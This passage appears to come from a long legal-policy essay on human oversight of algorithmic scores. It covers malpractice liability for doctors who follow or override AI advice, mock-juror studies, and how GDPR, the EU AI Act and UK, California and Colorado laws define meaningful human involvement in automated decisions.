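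The outcomes in the table could change as more doctors use these systems. If enough competent doctors follow a system's unusual advice, doing so becomes accepted practice, and a doctor who follows it has a defence even when the advice is wrong. Doctors who reject the advice would probably stay protected for longer, because many courts accept any approach that a respectable minority of the profession uses. Traditional doctrine thus gives doctors little reason to defer to the system.

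### When ignoring a score becomes evidence of negligence

A legal duty to consult complicates liability. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In other states, the breach is only evidence of negligence. A doctor who prescribes an opioid without making the required database check could face this argument if the patient then overdoses, although some monitoring laws limit such claims. The claimant would also have to show that the check would have changed the outcome.

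A doctor who opens the record, sees a high score and prescribes anyway has obeyed the statute. But if the patient's family sues, the doctor can't claim not to have known about the score, and the family's expert can ask why a competent doctor who saw it did not lower the dose or at least offer naloxone. The best answer is a reason written down at the time, so a law that only requires consultation can lead doctors to justify their overrides in writing. Opening the record without reading it is particularly risky, because it leaves evidence that the doctor received the warning.

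Guidelines add to the legal risk if they specify what to do about a score. Courts generally treat a professional guideline or a hospital's own policy as evidence of the standard of care, but not conclusive proof. A guideline that advises doctors to "consider" a score is of little use to a claimant. One that advises them to reduce the dose above a certain score turns the prediction into a recommendation, and a doctor who departs from it has to explain why. Price and colleagues urged professional organisations to evaluate medical algorithms. Those evaluations would give courts better evidence than a company's user guide.

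Software also makes overrides easier to prove. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of how AI affects the specialty, reports that some institutions permanently record the AI's findings on the scans themselves. A lawyer can then show what the radiologist disagreed with.

### Mock jurors and the unusual dose

Under legal doctrine, the AI's advice should not matter, but jurors may take it into account. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the advice or rejects it and gives the other dose, and the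 treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

The four versions match the table's four cells in which the patient is injured. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

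| Doctor's decision | What doctrine predicts | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give standard dose | Probably not liable | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts advice to give unusual dose | Probably liable | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give unusual dose | Probably not liable | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
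| Rejects advice to give standard dose | Probably liable | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

The ratings let us separate the effect of following the AI from the effect of giving standard care. In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, both for the standard dose (5.77 against 4.55) and for the unusual dose (5.09 against 3.87). Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one raised the rating by only 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI. Agreement with the AI, which is irrelevant under legal doctrine, therefore raised ratings nearly twice as much as standard care did.

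For US adults in 2023, the same calculation gives 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but both effects are less than half as large as in the earlier study. They worded the question differently and told participants to imagine themselves as jurors, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the public has become less impressed by AI.

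German doctors gave colleagues who accepted the AI's advice about the same rating whether the dose was standard or unusual. German adults gave doctors no credit for following unusual advice. All the groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. That doctor departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice, so rejecting the AI's advice cannot alone explain the low rating.

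Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is unlikely to stop doctors from using AI and may even encourage it. Their results support a more modest version of this claim, because participants rated the doctors' decisions and did not reach verdicts. All but one of the group averages were above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many participants found even the disfavoured decisions defensible. Participants heard no expert witnesses, and most real claims settle before a jury hears them, although both sides negotiate with a jury's likely reaction in mind. Every version of the story included an AI system, so the experiments cannot show whether doctors would be safer from liability without one.

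### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, led an experiment that did include a group without AI. According to Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, an account published by Brown's medical school, more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

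| What participants heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, with a figure for how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Disagreeing with an AI that was right raised the radiologist's risk of losing the case by more than 15 percentage points. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered that risk by only about six points, and this drop could be due to chance, since each group had at most about 270 people.

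When participants learned how often the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, support for the patient over the radiologist fell to a third, perhaps because they realised that some bleeds are hard for anyone to see. Bernstein told Garris that once people knew the AI was imperfect, they also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

Jurors in a lawsuit see a very unusual sample of overrides. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding and 90 of the flags are false. A radiologist dismisses 80 of the false flags and, by mistake, one of the 10 true ones. This is excellent oversight, because the radiologist has overridden 89% of the wrong flags and only 10% of the correct ones, a difference of 79 percentage points. But only the patient with the missed bleed is likely to sue, so the jury hears about a doctor who ignored a correct warning. Telling the jury the AI's error rate gives them a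 little of the missing context.

The verdicts also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Among participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. Among those told that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers works.

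The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and disagreed with the same correct AI flag. Mock jurors seem to have forgiven the error more readily when the radiologist had formed an independent opinion first. They may also have given credit for looking twice, which the experiment could not rule out because it did not include a radiologist who read the scan twice with the AI's help.

### Whether fear of liability changes decisions

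These experiments measure how outsiders judge doctors, and doctors may not know or care what mock jurors think. But doctors do worry about legal liability. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, doctors were wary of the legal risk when their assessment of a patient differed from an AI recommendation. One psychiatrist expected to be at fault after a patient's suicide even if the machine had been wrong. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

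Neither the interviews nor the mock trials measured whether worry changes a doctor's decisions. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice norms may work indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. This seems likely. A hospital that hears about the 75% figure could tell its radiologists to document every disagreement with the AI. Disagreeing would then take more work, even for radiologists who had read none of the research.

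Research unrelated to AI provides stronger evidence that liability affects treatment. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over care in military hospitals but their family members could. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), they estimated that this immunity reduced the intensity of hospital treatment by about 5%, with no detectable harm to patients. Doctors appear to respond to the threat of being sued, but only modestly. The effect on AI overrides could be larger, because the software records each one, or smaller, because overrides seldom lead to a claim. Researchers could test this directly by giving radiologists the same scans and AI flags under different liability rules and comparing what they report.

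### The rule against discriminating through a tool

Most of these pressures encourage doctors to follow a score, but a federal anti-discrimination rule creates some pressure in the other direction. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools" in a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210.

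According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the definition covers any tool, automated or not, that a healthcare provider uses to support clinical decisions. This includes paper checklists as well as neural networks. Under the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. They had to comply with both duties by 1 May 2025.

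NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score falls within the duty to identify tools because it uses a patient's age and sex. It also gives the most weight to a history of medication for opioid addiction, and that addiction can be a disability. A clinic that uses the score therefore has to consider for itself whether the score leads staff to treat some patients unfairly, instead of leaving that question to the company.

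Pendo and Oliva (2024) go further in *Disability Discrimination by Clinical Algorithm*, arguing that a provider who uncritically relies on a monitoring score to refuse treatment may be breaking disability law. Most complaints about biased algorithms concern tools that look neutral but affect some groups more than others. Pendo and Oliva say monitoring scores are different because their purpose is to pick out people who have or seem to have a drug problem. A doctor who turns a patient away because of the score, without assessing them individually, would then be treating that patient worse because of a real or perceived disability.

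The argument is strongest when a clinic automatically rejects anyone above a certain score. It is weaker when a doctor has examined the patient and can give another reason for the rejection, as most doctors probably can. Patients would also have to find out that the score affected the decision.

The rule was still in force in mid-2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) does not list section 92.210 among those parts and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. On 16 July 2026, the eCFR still contained the deadline for the duties on decision tools. In a June statement, HHS promised to keep enforcing the regulation's protections for race, age and disability.

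A week after that July date, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others without anyone intending it. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination on the grounds listed in Title VI and three other laws, so the change could make it harder to challenge a tool with an unintended racial bias. HHS did not address decision tools when it announced the change. Disability claims rest on a different law, and Pendo and Oliva's argument does not depend on disparate impact.

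Enforcement was already in doubt. The American College of Radiology, a professional body, observed in 2025 that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised itself, which made its intentions less clear. The rule also acts mainly on institutions. HHS can order a hospital to take remedial action, but a doctor who fears losing a licence to prescribe will hardly feel that pressure.

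### The moral crumple zone

Following a score may not always protect an official or doctor from blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the blame for a bad score often falls on the nearest human rather than on whoever designed it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human takes the blame for an automated system that they barely control, which protects the system and its makers.

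One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

A duty to consult can produce the same arrangement, because a human still formally makes the decision. American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to clinical software, partly because the software only advises and the doctor decides. Bamboo Health's statements that NarxCare never replaces a doctor's judgment are good advice, but they also fit this legal argument. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence, and contracts can shift that cost to another party. By contrast, Digital Diagnostics, which sells a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease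 on its own, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes.

Many doctors accept this division of responsibility. Medical Economics reported that Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU, who generally agreed that they kept final responsibility even when they used AI. They may be right in their own case, since a surgeon can look at the patient, just as a radiologist can look at the scan. Elish's idea applies better to a Kentucky judge who had a few minutes on the telephone, or a Polish clerk who had five minutes per person and no access to the formula.

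Elish's argument seems to conflict with Albright's idea that recommendations shift blame away from the person who follows them. But a person can carry most of the blame for a wrong score and still be safer following it. Let *p* be the chance, in the person's own estimate, that the score is wrong. Let *D* be the personal cost of wrongly departing from the score, and *F* the personal cost of wrongly following it. The person does better to override when

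(1 − *p*) × *D* < *p* × *F*

which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *F*). Suppose that *D* is 10 and *F* is 5. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the score is wrong faces an expected cost of 4 from overriding it and 3 from following it. Overriding pays only above 67%. So this person follows a score that they believe is probably wrong, and takes the blame if it is. The crumple zone is the 5, and the pressure to defer comes from the difference between 5 and 10.

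The radiologists in Bernstein's study were in a similar position. Mock jurors often held them liable for missing a bleed when the AI had missed it too, but did so more often when the AI had found it.

A threshold above 50% can be reasonable. If a missed bleed does far more harm than an unnecessary second look, a radiologist should be very sure before dismissing a flag. Problems arise when the consequences for the decision-maker differ from those for the person affected, as when refusing an opioid is safer for the doctor than for the patient.

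## What data protection and AI laws demand of the human who decides

Unlike liability rules, which apply after a decision has gone wrong, data protection and AI laws set conditions in advance. Some of the strictest conditions apply only if no human really took part in the decision, so organisations have a reason to show that someone did. A duty to consult a score makes this easy to show on paper, because an official always signs the decision.

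### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

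The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee between the software and the person. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

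The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan, and SCHUFA's software did that automatically. The effect on the woman was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision, whatever a bank employee did with it afterwards.

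The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If it had counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies, even if nobody complains about it. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring was enough to authorise it.

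### How much deference makes a decision automatic

The ruling concerns credit agencies and contracts, but much of its reasoning would also apply when a ministry calculates a profile and a clerk nearly always accepts it, as in Poland's abandoned profiling scheme. The clerks' power to override the profile would not by itself have exempted the scheme from that reasoning, since banks were also free to lend to people with poor SCHUFA scores.

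The Court did not set a percentage above which a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score. It relied on a finding about people with poor scores, so the overall adherence rate may be the wrong figure to use. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. It refuses 98 of the 100 applicants with poor scores. It also refuses 300 of the 900 applicants with good scores, for other reasons such as an unstable income. Its decisions match the scores in 698 cases, an adherence rate of about 70%, even though it refuses almost every applicant with a poor score.

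Bank staff might also have refused those 98 people after studying each application and independently agreeing with the score. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't prove that the bank "draws strongly" on the score, which is a claim about cause. The Court didn't have to decide whether the score caused the refusals, because it accepted the German court's finding about how banks behave. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. An agency could therefore win on different facts, and its best evidence would be a record of what its staff thought before they saw the score.

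A test based on match rates could also lead an agency to tell clerks to override a few scores every week to improve its figures. That would make its decisions look more human without making any of them better.

Polish clerks and Spanish police officers supply many of the answers used to compute the result, which makes it harder to say whether the result is solely automated. A court might find that a profile isn't solely automated if a clerk had to interpret someone's life to fit the questionnaire, or it might treat the clerk as merely entering data. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't resolve this. Police work against crime also falls largely under a separate EU directive, which restricts automated decisions in a similar way.

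Even if a court found that a public scheme made automated decisions, the scheme could still be lawful, because a statute can authorise them. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, the statute would have to require sound statistical methods and measures to correct errors. It would also have to give people at least the right to human intervention, to give their side and to challenge the decision. Poland's scheme gave unemployed people no right of appeal, so it would probably have failed. But human intervention relies on a second person, who may defer to the score as readily as the first did.

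### Explaining the score to the person it describes

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court ruled on what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court handling the dispute, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

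The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. A company can meet this requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. It could say, for instance, that an application would have succeeded if the customer had lived at the same address for two years instead of six months.

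A company can't refuse to explain merely by claiming trade secrecy. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, by contrast, required only a written warning that COMPAS's formula was secret.

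An explanation like the one about the address would also help an official who has to consult the score. A clerk who learned that a recent move had lowered the score could ask why the person had moved. But the right to an explanation belongs to the person being scored, so the official may still not know the reasons for the score.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions. If a human really decides, the person affected may learn less about the score, even if it strongly influenced the decision. An organisation that persuades a court that its clerks exercise judgment could therefore avoid both the ban on automated decisions and the duty to explain how its software works.

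### What the EU AI Act requires of providers

Under the EU AI Act, an organisation gains much less by putting a human in charge. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in lending, recruitment, public benefits, policing and the courts. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is itself one of the requirements that high-risk systems have to meet.

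Article 14 sets out that condition for the provider, meaning the company or authority that develops the system. The provider must supply it in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
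- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Each item concerns what the overseers are able to do. Article 14 does not require proof that they catch errors, nor does it set a minimum share of errors they must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but nobody has to show that the second person ever corrects the first.

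A regulator could argue that the Act requires providers to let real users work with a system and count the wrong outputs they notice. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Article 9 requires providers to test whether their systems meet the Act's requirements, including this one. The argument is reasonable, but a provider could reply that the Act only requires it to make oversight possible, and that a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a working override button do so.

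The Commission's draft guidelines don't settle this dispute, because they interpret Article 6, on classification, not what oversight has to achieve. Technical standards might eventually settle it, but they are late. So regulators have yet to choose between the checklists and the tests with real users that Langer, Lazar and Baum compared.

The duty concerning automation bias is probably the weakest on the list, because someone who is told about the bias on the first day of a job may still develop it over the following months. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. This reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious mistakes when the systems later gave wrong answers.

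### What the Act requires of the organisation that uses the system

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a job centre. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must generally tell people if the system helps to make decisions about them.

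The article doesn't mention time or caseloads, though "support" could include enough time to read a file, which Polish clerks lacked. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it doesn't forbid a rule that makes staff justify every override but lets them accept the output without giving reasons. The logs will record the system's output but needn't include what the overseer thought before seeing it.

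The word "authority" in Article 26 may have more effect. Spain's rules for VioGén let police officers raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. If the Act covers VioGén, its software could satisfy Article 14 by offering a lower level, even if police policy forbade officers to choose it. It is debatable whether those officers would have the authority that Article 26 requires. The ministry could answer that oversight exists to reduce risk, which is also the purpose of the one-way rule.

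It is unclear whether the Act covers VioGén. The Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Poland's questionnaire, which used points and cut-offs. It is harder to predict whether it covers formulas fitted to data. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it can apply to a simple checklist as well as to a neural network.

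Article 86 gives people a right to have the deployer explain the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most listed high-risk systems. It applies when a decision based on a system's output significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it clearly covers decisions that a human made with the help of a score.

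The explanation may not show whether an official deferred to the score, though. Officials can write that the score was one factor among several whether they considered it carefully or followed it without thinking.

### When these duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit, employment, public services and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

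Many public bodies have longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An agency that already runs a risk score could therefore have more than three years before the Act's oversight rules bind it.

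The amendments did not postpone Article 86. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these systems don't apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little effect before then.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they now only have to help staff develop that understanding, and they explicitly don't have to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

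### Britain, California and Colorado

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This is close to the SCHUFA test of whether the official drew strongly on the score, although British courts don't have to follow that judgment. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

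Whether a decision counts as automated matters less in Britain than before, because it has dropped the general ban on significant automated decisions and kept tight limits mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment, challenge it and have a human intervene.

California defines human involvement in more detail. Its rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. A reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that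 meets all three is outside the rules. One that doesn't must let people opt out of the automated decision or, in many cases, appeal to a human who can overturn it.

Colorado's law reaches further. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a bill that repealed the state's 2024 AI act before it took effect, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, unlike California, has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. However, if the reviewer always exercises independent judgment, the organisation might argue that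 the output did not influence the decision.

When such a decision goes against someone, the organisation must describe the technology's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and training for the task. They must also consider the primary evidence, have enough information to understand what produced the output, and "not default to the system output". This last condition comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring reviewers to exercise judgment, rather than just giving them the means to do so. The person can also demand that false data be corrected, but can't demand that the score be corrected.

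Neither state's law would cover most of the American tools that judges and doctors have to consult. California's rules apply to businesses above a certain size. DLA Piper (2026) notes that they leave out public benefits, which Colorado's law includes. Colorado's list of covered decisions does not mention bail or sentencing. The law also exempts most healthcare providers, so it would seldom apply to a Colorado doctor who checks a NarxCare score.

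### One clerk under two definitions

A hypothetical clerk decides on rental applications for a large corporate landlord, a type of decision that both states cover. Software scores 1,000 applicants and recommends rejecting 300 of them. The clerk reads every file, understands the score and may override it. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires a written explanation that a manager will read. The clerk disagrees with 40 of the 300 rejections but has time to explain only 10, and lets the other 30 stand.

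| Clerk's own view of the recommended rejection | Applicants | Result | California | Colorado, under the draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 260 | Rejected | Probably outside the rules | Covered unless the company shows otherwise |
| Disagrees but writes no explanation | 30 | Rejected | Probably outside the rules | Covered unless the company shows otherwise |
| Disagrees and writes an explanation | 10 | Accepted | Probably outside the rules | No adverse decision to review |

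The company has a good argument that it meets California's definition. The clerk knows how to use the score, analyses it alongside the file and has authority to change the result. Having to explain a change discourages the clerk from using that authority but doesn't remove it. A lawyer for the 30 could argue that their rejections went against the clerk's analysis, but the definition concerns authority to act on the analysis, which the clerk had. If the company's argument holds, the 30 have no right under these rules to opt out or appeal.

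In Colorado, the clerk's involvement doesn't determine whether the law applies. The law covers the 30 because the recommendation plainly changed their outcome. For the 260, it may have changed nothing, because the clerk would have rejected them anyway. An outsider can't tell the two groups apart, since every file in both contains a recommendation to reject and the clerk's click.

The state attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 would address this with a presumption. Crenshaw (2026) describes the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. If the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome matched it, the rules would presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The company could rebut this, for example by showing that the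 decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw objects that the draft confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy, because a careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool triggers the presumption every time. The first point is correct. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the company can do that far more easily than a rejected tenant. It could separate the 260 from the 30 by having the clerk note a provisional decision before seeing the score.

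The rebuttal is riskier for the 30 if general evidence is enough. The company could truthfully show that its clerk reads every file, and a regulator might then conclude that the clerk made all 290 rejections independently. But in this example the clerk spotted the 30 doubtful rejections and gave way when it came to writing them up, so evidence that the clerk read the files doesn't show that those 30 decisions were independent.

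The Chamber also wants the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria and cut-offs set by people, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion of their own. This would exempt many simple checklists, even though a fixed cut-off can influence a clerk as strongly as a machine learning model can. Kentucky's 12-question bail form influenced judges in this way.

Suppose some of the 290 rejected applicants ask for a review. The statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override, who must consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. Crenshaw maintains that it requires only the training and the authority. According to the law firm Seyfarth, an earlier draft of the rules, from August, would have required a documented review, with an independent reviewer where feasible.

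"Default" could refer only to the reviewer's attitude, or also to the procedure. On the first reading, the company could give the second reviewer the same screen the first clerk used, on which upholding a rejection takes one click and reversing it takes a written explanation. On the second, that screen would break the rule. The second reading is better, because even a reviewer with an open mind can uphold the rejection for lack of time to write an explanation.

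The EU's approach would probably produce a different result. The company rejected 290 of the 300 applicants whom the software marked for rejection, or 97%, which is close to the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA judgment. A court might therefore treat the score as the decision, even though the clerk read every file and agreed with 260 of the rejections. The court would then protect the other 30 applicants, but for a reason that applies equally to everyone else the company turned down. None of the three approaches would clearly stop the company from requiring the clerk to explain an initial decision only when it overrides the score.

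## How a duty to consult could leave room for judgment

Most laws that require a human to oversee a score leave details like this to the organisation using the score. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 statutes, bills, guidance papers and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and asked whether people can perform the oversight these policies assign them.

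### Green's two objections

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green finds three conditions in them: the person must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all other relevant information.

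Green first objects that people can't do this reliably. Officials in courts and child protection can usually override a score already, and most of the studies Green cites find that they do it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training has not eliminated automation bias. Agencies also tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that spotting these mistakes is harder than making the prediction yourself.

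The other objection is that a human in charge makes a bad tool look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better oversight would not always meet this objection, because if a tool would be unjust even when accurate, a competent overseer only makes the tool harder to oppose.

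Green would still let agencies use algorithms alongside human judgment, but an agency would first have to publish a written case that the tool suits the decision, with evidence that staff can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology. If a decision needs discretion, people would keep making it without the tool unless there was good evidence that the tool improves such decisions.

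In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi are similarly sceptical of what they call the "Better Together" argument, that a person with a machine decides better than a person alone. They worry less about errors than about values. A score draws attention to what an agency can count, and there is no correct prison sentence to check a judge's decision against. They also cite an experiment in which the warnings Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

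### Whether some correction is better than none

The obvious defence of human oversight is that even a mediocre official will catch some errors. But the same official will also spoil some correct results. Let *w* be the share of scores that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong scores that the official overrides, and *f* the share of correct ones. Overrides reduce the total number of errors only if

*w* × *h* > (1 − *w*) × *f*

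If 10% of scores are wrong, an official must override wrong scores at more than nine times the rate of correct ones to do more good than harm. An official who overrides half the wrong scores can therefore override at most about 5.5% of the correct ones. Someone who overrides at random, as most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges seemed to, does more harm than good whenever fewer than half the scores are wrong.

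The defence works better when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If missing a child in danger does ten times the harm of an unnecessary visit, a hotline can tolerate many mistaken overrides that lead to visits. Spain's rule that police may raise a risk level but not lower it follows the same logic.

Another reply is that much of the evidence for Green's first objection comes from people with little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks they knew little about. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the general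 public. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, which is also bad oversight.

Professionals can make both mistakes at once. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and were paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed in a real task. Some decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI or from a generic one that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them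 to discriminate.

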